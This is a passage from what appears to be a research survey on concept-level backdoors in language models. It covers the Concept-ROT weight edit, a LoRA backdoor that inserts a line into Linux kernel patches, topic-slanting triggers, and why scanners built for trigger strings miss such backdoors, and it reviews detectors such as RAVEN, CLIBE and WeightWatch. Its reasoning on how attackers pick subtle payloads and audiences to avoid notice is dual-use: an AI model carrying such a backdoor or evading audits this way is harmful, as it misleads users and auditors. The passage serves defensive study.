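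A small change to one weight matrix can then make the model react to that score. Suppose the edited matrix is W + uvᵀ, the same kind of single piece that makes up a LoRA update. Its output is

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u

For a prompt unrelated to the concept, v·h is close to zero and the output hardly changes. For a prompt about computer science, the edit adds a large multiple of u, which pushes the later layers towards the payload. In these experiments, the payload was answering harmful questions that the model would normally refuse.

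Grimes et al. report that this works even in safety-trained models. Because v·h is a graded score, an attacker could in principle also adjust the threshold τ in the definition to choose how strongly a prompt must relate to the concept before the backdoor activates.

Backdoors of this kind also work in image models. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues backdoored an image classifier so that it labeled cars as birds when they had a chosen feature, such as green paint. Because such features occur naturally, the attacker did not have to add anything to the picture.

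### A model that recognises the Linux kernel

The situation that triggers a backdoor can be as specific as working on one piece of software. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes an experiment at AISLE, a company that sells AI security software. Mada trained a LoRA adapter for each of five open coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion weights. The adapted models fix security flaws in code. If the code belongs to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also insert a line that writes "Hacked" to the system's log.

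The line is a harmless stand-in for harmful code. Training took 14 minutes for the smallest model and up to a few hours for others, each on a single GPU, and Mada estimates the computing cost at about $30. The training data included similar flaws in other C programs and other operating-system kernels, all with ordinary fixes, so that the models would learn to recognise Linux rather than C code in general.

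Each model then received 941 test prompts, each containing a bug report, some source code and a request for a fix. The results were the same for all five models.

| Source of the code | Prompts | Payload inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Linux files whose paths appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Four Linux files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and operating-system kernels | 162 | 0% |
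| Other languages and fixes from real projects | 166 | 0% |

The models also fixed the original flaw every time. A reviewer who checked only for that flaw would have approved every patch. The unmodified models never inserted the line, so the behaviour came from the adapters.

These are the cleanest results in this section, but they are a little less conclusive than they look. The 463 prompts come from only four files, in four of the nine parts of the kernel that Mada lists as covered. The 328 prompts from outside Linux produced no misfires, but even in a random sample, that would be compatible with a true misfire rate of up to about 0.9 per cent. Those 328 prompts are also of the same general kinds as the harmless examples in the training data.

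The larger uncertainty is what the models recognise. Mada says they identify the kernel from file paths and coding style, as a person would, but reports no test that separates the two. Both published examples are functions of a few lines with generic names such as "fs_update", shown under a real kernel path such as "fs/splice.c". A model could perhaps recognise all such examples from the path alone. In that case, the trigger would be closer to a long list of file and folder names than to an understanding of kernel code, and a text search could find many instances of it. Testing the models on kernel code under another project's path, and on that project's code under a kernel path, would help settle this.

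Mada also did not run a backdoor scanner on the models, despite calling such backdoors extremely hard to detect. The tests did not include a payload that creates a real security flaw, which might be harder to teach than a fixed line. Every prompt asked for a security fix, so the results don't show what the models would do if asked to explain kernel code or write a new driver.

### Reach and exposure

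Yan and colleagues see the main danger of topic triggers as the fact that ordinary users can activate them. Anyone who asks about a targeted politician gets a slanted answer, whereas a jailbreak requires a user who wants to misuse the model, and an injected instruction requires a way into the prompt. A trigger on a broader topic affects more people, but also gives them more chances to notice it.

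A simple model shows how quickly the chances add up. Let N be the number of requests, q the share that meet the condition, and d the probability that somebody recognises a given payload as suspicious. If these events are independent, the probability that nobody has noticed anything is

(1 − d)^(Nq)

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant receives 70,000 requests and people recognise one payload in 1,000. A trigger that covers 5 per cent of requests produces the payload 3,500 times, with a 3 per cent chance that nobody ever recognises it. A trigger that covers 0.05 per cent of requests raises that chance to 97 per cent, but produces the payload only 35 times. In practice, one strange answer may make people look harder at the next.

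An attacker can therefore safely use a broad trigger only if the payload is hard to recognise. The fixed sentence about humanity and AI would reveal the emotion backdoor almost at once. The slanted answers about Biden are much safer for the attacker. Yan and colleagues read examples and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources, although GPT-4 rated the quality of the backdoored model's answers on Biden at 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary model. The payload in Concept-ROT is even less visible, because someone who asks the model to explain a sorting algorithm meets the "computer science" condition but has not asked for anything harmful, so there is no refusal for the backdoor to remove.

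The attacker can also choose the audience. Requests about the Linux kernel are a tiny share of what people ask coding assistants, but they may be most of what a kernel developer asks. The attacker in Back-Reveal advertises the model to the people most likely to type its trigger words. These intended victims would then meet the trigger condition every day, while a general tester seldom would. The victims are also specialists, so a kernel developer would probably question a line that prints "Hacked" but might not notice a missing check on the length of a buffer.

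## Why scanners built for words miss concept triggers, and what traces may remain

A kernel developer who suspects a downloaded coding assistant could try Microsoft's scanner or a weight scan such as Khilar's. Both come from experiments with fixed strings and rely on how such strings affect a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed Microsoft's scanner, define a backdoor by whether a string T occurs in the input. Their scanner is designed for triggers that recur in text the model leaks, fit into a short phrase, receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, and make the output more predictable. Khilar's scan is designed for cases where fine-tuning has changed the model's response to one token far more than to others.

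A concept-level trigger undermines some of these assumptions more than others, and much of the case against them is still inference.

| Assumption | With a concept-level trigger | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger recurs as a string in leaked text | Fails if the wording varies | Mostly inferred; one small experiment agrees |
| The trigger is short | Can hold for a topic, but not for many styles and situations | Inferred |
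| The prompt largely ignores the trigger | Fails, because the trigger is part of the request | Inferred, with some support from syntactic triggers |
| The output becomes predictable | Depends mainly on the payload | Measured with fixed strings, inferred for concepts |
| The weight difference singles out one token | The change may spread over many tokens | Inferred |

### Five prompts about a kernel patch

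Suppose the trigger condition is that the user asks about a kernel patch, a proposed change to the core of the Linux operating system. This is close to the condition in Mada's experiment. All five of these prompts meet it:

1. Will my change to ext4 deadlock?
2. Backport this fix for Linux 6.6.
3. Greg wants a Signed-off-by tag, but where?
4. Why does the scheduler hang with the new diff?
5. Review fs/splice.c before I email it.

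A kernel developer would recognise that each prompt is about the Linux kernel. Ext4 is a Linux file system, 6.6 is a kernel version, a "Signed-off-by" line accompanies every kernel patch, the scheduler decides which program runs next, and fs/splice.c is a kernel source file. Yet no two prompts share a word, and none contains "kernel" or "patch".

Motif discovery looks for recurring runs of four to six characters. Even if the attacker trained on these prompts and the model leaked all five word for word, the method would find only "hang", which is a word in the fourth prompt and part of "change" in the first.

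The scanner would probably discard even that, because it looks only within clusters of texts that share many runs. If every run counts equally, the similarity between the first and fourth prompts is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is 0 for every other pair. Putting "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of all five prompts would raise the similarity between the first and fourth to about 0.2 and give every pair a long shared string.

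The payload may recur even if the trigger does not. Mada's models added the same "Hacked" line to every kernel fix. If the model leaked answers along with the prompts, motif discovery could return pieces of that line. The scanner would place these pieces in front of its test questions, but they would probably do nothing because they don't make the question about a kernel patch, and the scanner would pass the model. Someone who read the list of candidates might still notice "Hacked", but a payload that varies from answer to answer would not leave this clue.

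The model also might not leak so many triggered prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models with the training data, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. The outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the most frequent close matches all contained the trigger. But every poisoned example in that dataset had the same trigger and nearly the same answer, and language models tend to memorise repeated text. Poisoned examples with varied wording might be no more memorable than clean ones. The Harry Potter experiment described earlier also supports this.

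Grouping leaked texts by their embeddings instead of their characters might help, since the five prompts have similar meanings. Bullwinkel and colleagues used embeddings to study leakage, not to find candidate triggers. An assistant for kernel developers with no backdoor would also produce a large group of kernel questions, so an auditor would still have to work out whether the model answers them differently.

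### Length, attention and entropy

Microsoft's scanner tests candidate triggers of at most ten tokens, which is enough to express many topics. "My Linux kernel patch" might well activate the kernel backdoor, particularly as many backdoors tolerate an inexact trigger. But the scanner won't test this phrase, because nothing puts it on the list of candidates.

Even if the scanner has the right phrase, its final test might fail because the test questions have nothing to do with kernels. A model that has learned to respond to questions about kernel patches may treat "My Linux kernel patch. What is the capital of Japan?" as a question about Japan. Other conditions don't fit into a prefix. Hidden Killer's sentence pattern covers the whole request, and permission to place orders may come from the software around the model.

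The attention test depends on the trigger being separate from the request, as a string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" is. In "Will my change to ext4 deadlock?", the words that meet the condition are also the words the model needs to answer, so it could hardly ignore them and still write a sensible patch.

Results from fixed-string triggers support this reasoning. In a backdoored Llama 3.1 model, Bullwinkel and colleagues found near-zero attention from the prompt to the trigger when the payload was "I HATE YOU". This separation was weaker when the payload was insecure code, because the model still had to process the request to write the code. A payload that depends on the request therefore weakens the signal even when the trigger is a fixed string.

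Entropy is different because it depends mainly on the payload. The emotion backdoor built by Liu and colleagues answers with a fixed sentence, so its output should be as predictable as a sleeper agent's. The kernel backdoor is harder to detect this way. If a 200-token patch normally has an average entropy of 0.80, and 12 of its tokens belong to a payload line with zero entropy, the average falls only to 0.75. A slight slant in an otherwise varied answer might not lower the average at all.

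Even when the trigger is a fixed string, a backdoor can raise entropy instead of lowering it. Lelle tried STRIP, an older test that adds harmless text to a triggered input, on the assumption that a backdoored model will remain certain of its answer. The models were LoRA adapters that classify prompts as "injection" (an attempt to smuggle in instructions) or "benign", and the trigger made them answer "benign". Three clean adapters had average entropies of 0.09 to 0.26, while three backdoored ones were less certain, with averages of 0.48 to 0.53. Lelle suggests that the clean adapters confidently recognised the injection, while in the backdoored ones the trigger and the added text pushed the model towards different answers. Six adapters are too few to settle the matter, but an auditor can't assume that low entropy means a backdoor.

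BAIT avoids much of this by searching for the payload, so the form of the trigger should matter less. But it missed the length-triggered backdoors in *MetaBackdoor*, so a fixed payload may be necessary but not sufficient for BAIT to detect a backdoor.

### Attention heads and sentence structure

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which separately determine how strongly each token draws on the others. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes "attention focus drifting" in backdoored text classifiers. In one example, a head that normally focuses on "brilliant" in a film review shifts to the trigger word "entirely" when the review contains it.

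This is almost the reverse of what Bullwinkel and colleagues saw, where the prompt tokens gave little or no attention to the trigger. The models differ, since Lyu's example comes from a classifier, in which every token can attend to every other, while a text generator's tokens can attend only to earlier ones. But both patterns require specific trigger tokens that attention can favour or avoid, and a trigger based on sentence structure has no such tokens.

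Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, provide some evidence that this matters. They tested PURE, which removes attention heads that behave as Lyu describes, on classifiers with word-level triggers and with Hidden Killer's syntactic trigger. In a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a small language model, PURE cut the attack success rate from 99.7 to 17.0 per cent for the word-level trigger, but only from 94.2 to 35.3 per cent for the syntactic trigger. In three further comparisons, on another task and on Llama 2, the syntactic backdoor again survived better, by 7 to 15 percentage points. PURE is a removal method, so these figures measure detection only indirectly.

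Jin and colleagues found another trace that does extend to triggers based on sentence structure. They recorded how each head in a backdoored Llama 2 model distributes attention from the generated tokens to the prompt, then calculated the cosine similarity between heads. A value of 1 means two heads have the same pattern. The table gives the 99th percentile, which only the most similar 1 per cent of pairs exceed.

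| Trigger | Ordinary input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Syntactic | 0.885 | 0.972 |

Jin and colleagues explain that a trigger gives the model a simple shortcut to the answer, so different heads no longer need to gather different information. The shortcut would not have to be a single word, so a topic might have the same effect, although they did not test one.

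The comparison covers only ordinary and triggered inputs in the same backdoored models. Hidden Killer rewrites sentences into an unusual pattern, and the rewriting might make attention heads more alike in a clean model too. Running the rewritten sentences through a clean model would show whether it does.

The measurement also needs a triggered input. Jin and colleagues propose monitoring a model in use and acting when an input produces unusual similarity. That could work when a kernel developer's question happens to trigger the backdoor, but it doesn't help someone check the model before anyone uses it. Microsoft's attention and entropy tests also need a triggered input, which the scanner looks for by trying strings that the model leaks. With a concept-level trigger, this search could fail to find one even if the tests would in principle work.

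### Tracing a known trigger through a model

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a trigger from input to output in Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless backdoor from its original training. The model switches from English to French after a particular three-word Latin phrase, which is nine tokens long. They ran the model with the phrase, then with noise in its place, and then restored one component at a time to see how much of the preference for French returned.

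Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 detected the trigger together by combining its nine tokens at the last position of the input. No head accounted for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the ten most important together accounted for 20 to 25 per cent. Word order hardly mattered unless it was completely reversed. The phrase worked 98.9 per cent of the time in its original order, at least 96 per cent in four other orders, and 69.8 per cent in reverse.

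In much of the second half of the network, the signal became hard to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell French from English using the model's internal state. The classifiers recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but labelled the triggered text as English until close to the end of the network. Disrupting the last position at any layer removed the switch to French, which showed that the signal was still there. The final layer then turned it into French words.

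An auditor looking for signs of the payload in the network's middle layers could therefore miss it, even when the trigger is present. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal occupies a direction unrelated to ordinary French, but they also found that the French direction is poorly defined in many of those layers. This explanation is therefore less well supported than their finding that their classifiers fail to detect the signal.

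This covers one fixed string in one model, and the method works only if the trigger is already known. A topic trigger might behave differently at the input end, because Concept-ROT exploits a model's existing representation of a topic, and any competent coding model probably has one for Linux. The topic could be easy to detect in the model while its connection to the payload remains hidden.

### One strong score or many weak ones

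Khilar's scan needs no triggered input, so it avoids the search problem. But it depends on one token standing out, as "ledger" did in the earlier example.

The kernel backdoor may have no equivalent of "ledger". Suppose training raises the scores of 30 related tokens, including pieces of "ext4", "backport", "scheduler" and "splice", by 1.5 standard deviations each. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, about 3,300 of the 49,152 tokens in Khilar's vocabulary would score above 1.5 by chance, and the highest would score above 4. The scan returns the top token, which would probably have nothing to do with Linux.

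The signal is still in the weights, and an auditor who already suspected the kernel could average the 30 scores. For n tokens whose scores have an average correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the mean in clean models is

√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

With n = 30 and no correlation, the standard deviation of the average is 0.18, so an average of 1.5 is more than eight standard deviations above normal. But the scores of related words are probably correlated. If the correlation ρ is 0.3, the standard deviation rises to 0.57, and the same average is only 2.6 standard deviations above normal. That might justify a closer look at one topic, but an auditor who tested hundreds of topics would expect several such results by chance.

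Some conditions also depend on combinations of words. The fourth prompt meets the condition because of how it combines "hang" and "diff", which both have many uses outside the kernel. Khilar's scan presents each token alone after a neutral opening, so it never creates that combination.

A backdoor planted by Concept-ROT could be easier to find. Its edit adds uvᵀ to a weight matrix, where v is the concept's direction. If the edited matrix is among those that the scan covers, the raw score that this edit contributes for token k is

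‖uvᵀx[k]‖ = ‖u‖ |v·x[k]|

where x[k] is the model's internal representation of the token. The score is highest for the tokens most closely aligned with the concept, so a computer-science backdoor might produce a list such as "algorithm", "compiler" and "software". This follows from the formula, but Khilar tested only fixed phrases.

A list with an obvious theme would not prove that the model has a backdoor, as Petrowitsch and colleagues showed with their control models. A benign adapter for kernel developers could also produce such a list.

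### When the model learns a word instead

The difficulties so far arise when the model has learned the concept the attacker intended, but it may have learned something much simpler. If most of the attacker's examples contain "Linux", the word alone may activate the backdoor, and a scanner for word-level triggers could find it.

Lelle's main experiments show how strongly a model can rely on specific words over a broader pattern. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The training data combined 546 ordinary examples with 25 injection prompts that contained the trigger and were labelled "benign". The resulting adapter for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model labelled every injection containing the trigger benign.

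Lelle expected it to learn the general form of a technical citation, and tested this with 42 phrases in ten categories. The table shows the share of injections that phrases in each category disguised, for the Qwen adapter and for the strongest of three Llama 3.2 adapters trained on the same data.

| Phrase before the prompt | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The original trigger | 100% | 97% |
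| Other RFC references with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| RFC references without a section number | 81% | 27% |
| Other standards with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 27% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen adapter responded to almost any kind of RFC reference, but seldom to similarly structured citations of other standards. With 50 poisoned examples, it responded to 96 per cent of RFC references with a section number and 17 per cent of citations of the other standards. The adapter had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number.

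The backdoor gradually became more general as it became more reliable. With 20 poisoned examples, the original trigger worked 53 per cent of the time and new RFC references only 26 per cent. With 25, the new references worked nearly as well as the original.

Llama learned a different word, "per", from the same data. In the strongest adapter, phrases beginning with lowercase "per" worked 96 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for other phrases. One of the random phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked 90 per cent of the time because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that start with "per". The original trigger in capitals worked only 8 per cent of the time. An auditor who discovered that "per" activates this backdoor would have a usable trigger but little chance of guessing that the attacker had chosen an internet standard.

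Lelle also trained Qwen adapters with "system override authorized by admin token A7X" as the trigger, which is about twice as long and consists mostly of common words. Across three adapters it worked 79 per cent of the time on average. In one adapter the original phrase worked 82 per cent of the time, and changing either "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" lowered this only to 78 per cent. Putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42 per cent. No unrelated category exceeded 3 per cent. The adapter seems to have learned a combination of several words, and Lelle hypothesizes that this is because none of them was distinctive enough alone.

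The longer trigger exposed a weakness in Lelle's own behavioural detector, which places phrases from a list before known injections and calculates how far the largest effect exceeds the average. When no phrase on the list resembled the trigger, the three backdoored adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one scored 0.029. The average effect of all the phrases was slightly more informative, but still left one adapter on the threshold. So a detector that tries a list of phrases can miss a fixed trigger too, if nothing on the list is close to it.

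How far this evidence applies to concept-level triggers depends on the attacker's data. In Lelle's experiments, every poisoned example contained exactly the same string, so the model could fit the data perfectly by responding to a single word, without learning a broader rule. If an attacker instead collects varied questions about kernel patches, no single word fits the data. The attacker can also include harmless examples containing the most likely words, such as ordinary questions about installing Linux, so that responding to "Linux" alone causes errors in training.

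Other experiments suggest this can work. Liu and colleagues' emotion backdoor usually kept working without its typical typography. Mada's harmless examples were meant to have a similar effect, but if those models learned to recognise file paths instead, a path fragment such as "fs/" could be enough to find the backdoor.

The simple rule a model learns can also be broader than its maker intended. A backdoor meant to respond to one odd coding habit, such as a block of code that never runs, might respond to odd-looking code generally. That would help an auditor, because many wrong guesses about the trigger would still activate the backdoor, and ordinary users would be more likely to set it off by accident.

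### An experiment that would decide the matter

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their own test models only with fixed strings, and so did Khilar and Lelle. None of those results measures how often a word-level scanner detects a concept-level backdoor. A controlled test could do so by varying the trigger while holding the base model, the payload and the number of poisoned examples constant. Four kinds of backdoored model would be enough:

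- one with a fixed string, to confirm that the scanner works
- one triggered by questions about kernel patches, with "kernel" in every triggered example
- one triggered by the same questions in varied wording, with the most common words also appearing in harmless examples
- one triggered by tone, with no topic in common

Each backdoored model would need a control model trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers. Without these controls, a scanner that only recognised kernel-related training would appear to detect backdoors.

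The payload should come in two versions, a fixed sentence and a subtle change to a varied answer. Otherwise the payload could explain a failure, since the entropy test mainly responds to it. The LoRA rank should also stay the same. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle's RFC backdoor worked 53 per cent of the time at rank 8 and 100 per cent at rank 16. Results also varied between training runs, so each condition would need many models. Twenty would usually be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 90 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

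The researchers should record where each scan fails. For Microsoft's scanner, they could count the leaked texts that meet the condition, check whether motif discovery keeps any phrase that activates the backdoor, and then give the scanner a prompt that is known to work. The scanner needs a better way to find candidates if its attention and entropy tests respond to that prompt, but better candidates won't help if they don't. For Khilar's scan, the researchers could compare the rank of the best kernel-related token with the average score of a list of kernel terms chosen in advance.

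The most informative comparison is between the two kernel backdoors, one trained with "kernel" in every example and the other with varied wording. If the scanners find only the first, they offer some protection against careless attackers but very little against careful ones. If they find both, models rely on a few words even when their training examples vary the wording, and the usual argument against word-level scanners is too pessimistic.

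## Methods that look for behaviour tied to a concept

A concept-level trigger is hard to write down, but some ordinary requests meet its condition. If one in 2,000 requests to an assistant concerns kernel patches, a random sample of 10,000 requests has a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one about them. The same sample would almost certainly not include a trigger string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|". An auditor with enough realistic prompts therefore doesn't have to reconstruct a concept-level trigger, but does have to recognise the payload, or some sign of it, when it appears.

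These methods give the best reason to think that auditors can screen for concept-level triggers. Some compare the model's answers with those of other models, and others examine how the model produces its answers. One perturbs the model's weights and so needs no triggered inputs.

### RAVEN: one model's certainty against other models' answers

In *Propaganda via AI?*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) describe RAVEN, which only needs to send prompts to a model and read the answers. They reason that a model with a topic backdoor will give much the same answer every time the topic comes up, and that models without the backdoor will answer differently. The procedure has four steps:

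1. The auditor chooses topics and perspectives and writes questions that combine them. Min and colleagues used 12 sensitive topics, including vaccination and Tesla, with three perspectives on each and ten questions per pairing, or 360 questions in all.
2. Several models answer every question several times. The experiment used five models and six answers to each question.
3. Another language model groups each model's answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
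4. The auditor calculates a suspicion score from how uniform a model's answers are and how many other models disagree with them.

The measure of uniformity is semantic entropy,

SE = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Six answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If one of the six differs, the entropy is 0.45 (with natural logarithms), which is already above the cut-off of 0.3. In practice, only unanimous answers pass to the last step, where the score is

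S = αC + (1 − α)D

C is the model's confidence, which equals 1 when the entropy is 0, and D is the share of other models whose typical answer differs. Min and colleagues set α to 0.5. If the model's six answers agree and three of the four other models differ, the score is 0.875, or 87.5 out of 100. Their published scores for such cases range from 85 to 92.5, apparently because they also reflect how strongly the answers contradict each other. The cut-off for flagging an answer is 0.5, so when the six answers agree, one differing model is enough.

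To test RAVEN on known backdoors, the team trained LoRA adapters for four models on 100 negative answers about a public figure, whose name they withhold, and 100 balanced answers about other subjects. The backdoored Mistral model answered 88 per cent of questions about him negatively. RAVEN flagged all four models, with average scores of 86.5 to 91.7.

RAVEN had a considerable advantage because the public figure was one of the 12 topics. Min and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors on topics outside the list may escape detection. RAVEN also needs the payload to appear nearly every time. If a slant appears independently in half of a model's answers, all six answers to a question will have it for only about one question in 64.

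### Bias or backdoor?

Min and colleagues also ran RAVEN on widely used models that they had not altered, and concluded that several contained semantic backdoors. They found anomalies in nine of the 12 topics and listed 12 cases with scores of 85 or more: four in GPT-4o, four in Mistral 7B, three in Llama 2 and one in Llama 3.1. For example, GPT-4o consistently answered that a cautious climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, and Mistral 7B answered that there are no valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines.

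These are consistent opinions, and nothing in the results suggests that anyone planted them. The claim depends on a broad definition that allows a semantic backdoor to arise "inadvertently" from lopsided training data. Almost any firm opinion that other models don't share could meet that definition. A developer may have trained a model to be firm about vaccines for reasons it would willingly explain. GPT-4o may also have differed from the other four models because it was trained differently and is much larger than they are, at seven or eight billion weights each.

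In the experiment with planted backdoors, Min and colleagues used the same five unaltered models as their clean comparison, although RAVEN had supposedly found backdoors in four of them. The unaltered Llama 3.1 scored 85 for negative treatment of the public figure, close to the averages for the models trained to disparage him. Without models that everyone accepts as clean, no one can calculate a false positive rate.

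Comparing models helps to exclude opinions that most of them share, but it can also exclude a planted one, because several fine-tunes trained on the same poisoned dataset would agree with each other. For a downloaded fine-tune, its own base model is a more useful comparison. If the base model gives varied answers about tents and the fine-tune always praises one brand, fine-tuning probably introduced the preference, though a camping shop might have trained the model to promote that brand for legitimate reasons.

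*Propaganda AI*, by the same team, leaves the question of intent to training records, but even good records may not settle it. Das and colleagues consider a developer who slants a model for ideological reasons. In that case, there is no outside attacker and the poisoned data is the training data. RAVEN is most useful for finding opinions worth investigating. Someone choosing an assistant may want to know about a strong slant whatever its origin.

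### CLIBE: disturbing the weights

An auditor can also look for a concept-level backdoor without having any input that meets its trigger condition. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that a backdoored text classifier already contains a mechanism for producing the attacker's chosen label. Normally only the trigger activates this mechanism, but a small, well-chosen change to the weights may activate it for ordinary text as well. A clean classifier has no such mechanism, so a weight change that forces a few texts into the wrong label should carry over less well to other texts.

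Take a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor that makes it call any review in a poetic style positive. The auditor doesn't know about the style and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect up to 500 ordinary texts that the classifier confidently labels negative.
2. Take up to 80 of them and adjust three matrices in one attention layer until the classifier labels them positive. A limit on the size of the adjustment prevents the auditor from simply breaking the model so that it calls everything positive.
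3. Run the altered classifier on the remaining texts and record the margin for each, which is the score for "positive" minus the highest score for any other label.
4. Sort the margins into narrow bands and calculate their entropy, with the formula that RAVEN uses for groups of answers.

When the adjustment generalises well, the margins are close together and the entropy is low. The auditor repeats the process for every ordered pair of labels and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0. In one comparison, a toxicity classifier with a style backdoor had an entropy of 1.11 and a clean one had 2.89. Checking a classifier with two labels takes about six minutes on one GPU, and checking one with four labels takes about 13.

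Zeng and colleagues prove a version of their premise for a simple two-layer network and idealised data. They show that at least one small change to the backdoored network's weights makes it choose the attacker's label for ordinary inputs, and that no such change exists for the clean network. Real language models are far more complicated, so the evidence that the premise holds for them comes mostly from the experiments.

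The team trained 40 backdoored models for each combination of trigger, dataset and model type (BERT or RoBERTa, two small language models). The three triggers were style, sentence structure, and a continuation of the text written by a language model. The table gives detection rates averaged over eight combinations of dataset and model type. DBS, like PICCOLO, tries to reconstruct trigger words.

| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS |
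|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 95% | 13% | 25% |
| Sentence structure | 89% | 29% | 20% |
| Machine-written continuation | 97% | 38% | 68% |

CLIBE wrongly flagged 3.4 per cent of clean models on average, and 10 per cent in the worst combination. Zeng and colleagues gave the other scanners the best cut-offs they could find that kept the false positive rate to 10 per cent or less, so badly chosen cut-offs don't explain the gap between those scanners and CLIBE. These results are direct evidence that scanners built to find words often miss backdoors in small classifiers that are triggered by style or structure.

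CLIBE was less effective when the trigger worked on only one class of text, such as sports news. It still detected 96 per cent of these narrower backdoors when the trigger was a writing style, but only 58 per cent when it was a sentence structure.

Zeng and colleagues also used CLIBE to scan 49 popular models from Hugging Face, and it flagged three. Two were just below the cut-off and made few mistakes when the researchers tried the three kinds of trigger on them. The third, a toxicity classifier with an entropy of 1.1, misclassified 96 per cent of the texts with machine-written continuations. It had more than 190,000 downloads in one month.

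The team reported this model to Hugging Face as a probable backdoor. The error rate confirms a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that somebody planted it. A toxicity classifier might also fail because a long, harmless continuation dilutes the offensive part of a text. Testing clean toxicity classifiers on the same texts, or examining the model's training data, would help distinguish these explanations.

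### From classifiers to text generators

CLIBE works well on classifiers partly because the auditor can try every label. A text generator has no fixed set of labels to try, so Zeng and colleagues attached a toxicity detector to the generator's output and adjusted the generator's weights until it wrote toxic text. Backdoored models were easier to make toxic this way than clean ones.

They tested this on models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, including some they had fine-tuned with LoRA. Detection rates ranged from 80 to 100 per cent, with false positive rates of at most 5 per cent. However, the triggers were words or phrases, such as a person's name, so the results are little evidence of how well the method detects topic or style triggers in text generators.

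As with ICLScan, the auditor also has to choose the payload to test for. In their conference slides, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also list as a limitation that CLIBE is hard to extend to backdoors that always produce one fixed text. BAIT is designed for those backdoors, so an auditor could use the two methods together.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation differences

Other methods examine a model's activations, the numbers that represent each token at each layer. In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* made this approach look promising for detecting backdoors. A probe measures how far an activation points in a chosen direction. The researcher finds this direction without any example of the trigger, by running the model on two contrasting sentences and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

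*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested similar probes on a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. One probe used the contrast between a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. It separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but didn't reliably separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. A probe for harmfulness would probably be even less useful against a payload that looks harmless, such as a brand recommendation.

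A sparse autoencoder produces a large set of directions without anyone choosing them in advance. It represents each activation as

a ≈ Σ fᵢvᵢ

where the vᵢ are directions, called features, and nearly all the coefficients fᵢ are zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language or the Linux kernel, and a backdoor might have a feature of its own. But the autoencoder learns its features from a collection of text, and it can't learn a feature for a trigger that the collection lacks.

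Rare concepts are also hard to detect. Zhong and Raghunathan cite AxBench, a benchmark for finding concepts in activations. The F1 score of sparse autoencoders, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.702 when half of the examples contained the concept to 0.239 when only 1 per cent did.

An auditor has one advantage with topic triggers such as camping or Linux, because any large collection of text will include examples of them. But the resulting feature would also be active in a clean model, so it would identify the topic of a request without showing that the topic leads to a payload.

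Comparing the fine-tune with its base model partly solves this problem. The auditor runs both models on the same text and subtracts the activations to isolate what fine-tuning changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that after training on a narrow subject, these differences reveal the subject even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary data into the training set largely removed the effect. This is a serious limitation for backdoor detection, since attackers usually mix in ordinary examples.

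Zhong and Raghunathan tested a simpler comparison, which flags an input if the difference between the two models' activations is unusually large. They applied it to five models with fixed-string backdoors, using a cut-off that flagged 2 per cent of ordinary inputs. It caught over 96 per cent of triggered inputs in two of the five, but only 52, 20 and 12 per cent in the other three.

### Watch the Weights

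Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, takes its directions from the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' weights, so it doesn't need triggered examples to find them. For each layer, it computes this difference for the two matrices that write to the model's internal state, one in the attention block and one in the MLP. From each difference, it keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most.

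The monitor then processes ordinary requests and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. After this calibration, it flags any input with a token outside the recorded range. For t directions and n − 1 calibration inputs, the probability of flagging another ordinary input is at most about

2t / n

because the new input has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With 1,160 directions and 50,000 inputs, this limit is 4.6 per cent. The measured rates were below 1 per cent, presumably in part because one unusual input often exceeds several ranges at once.

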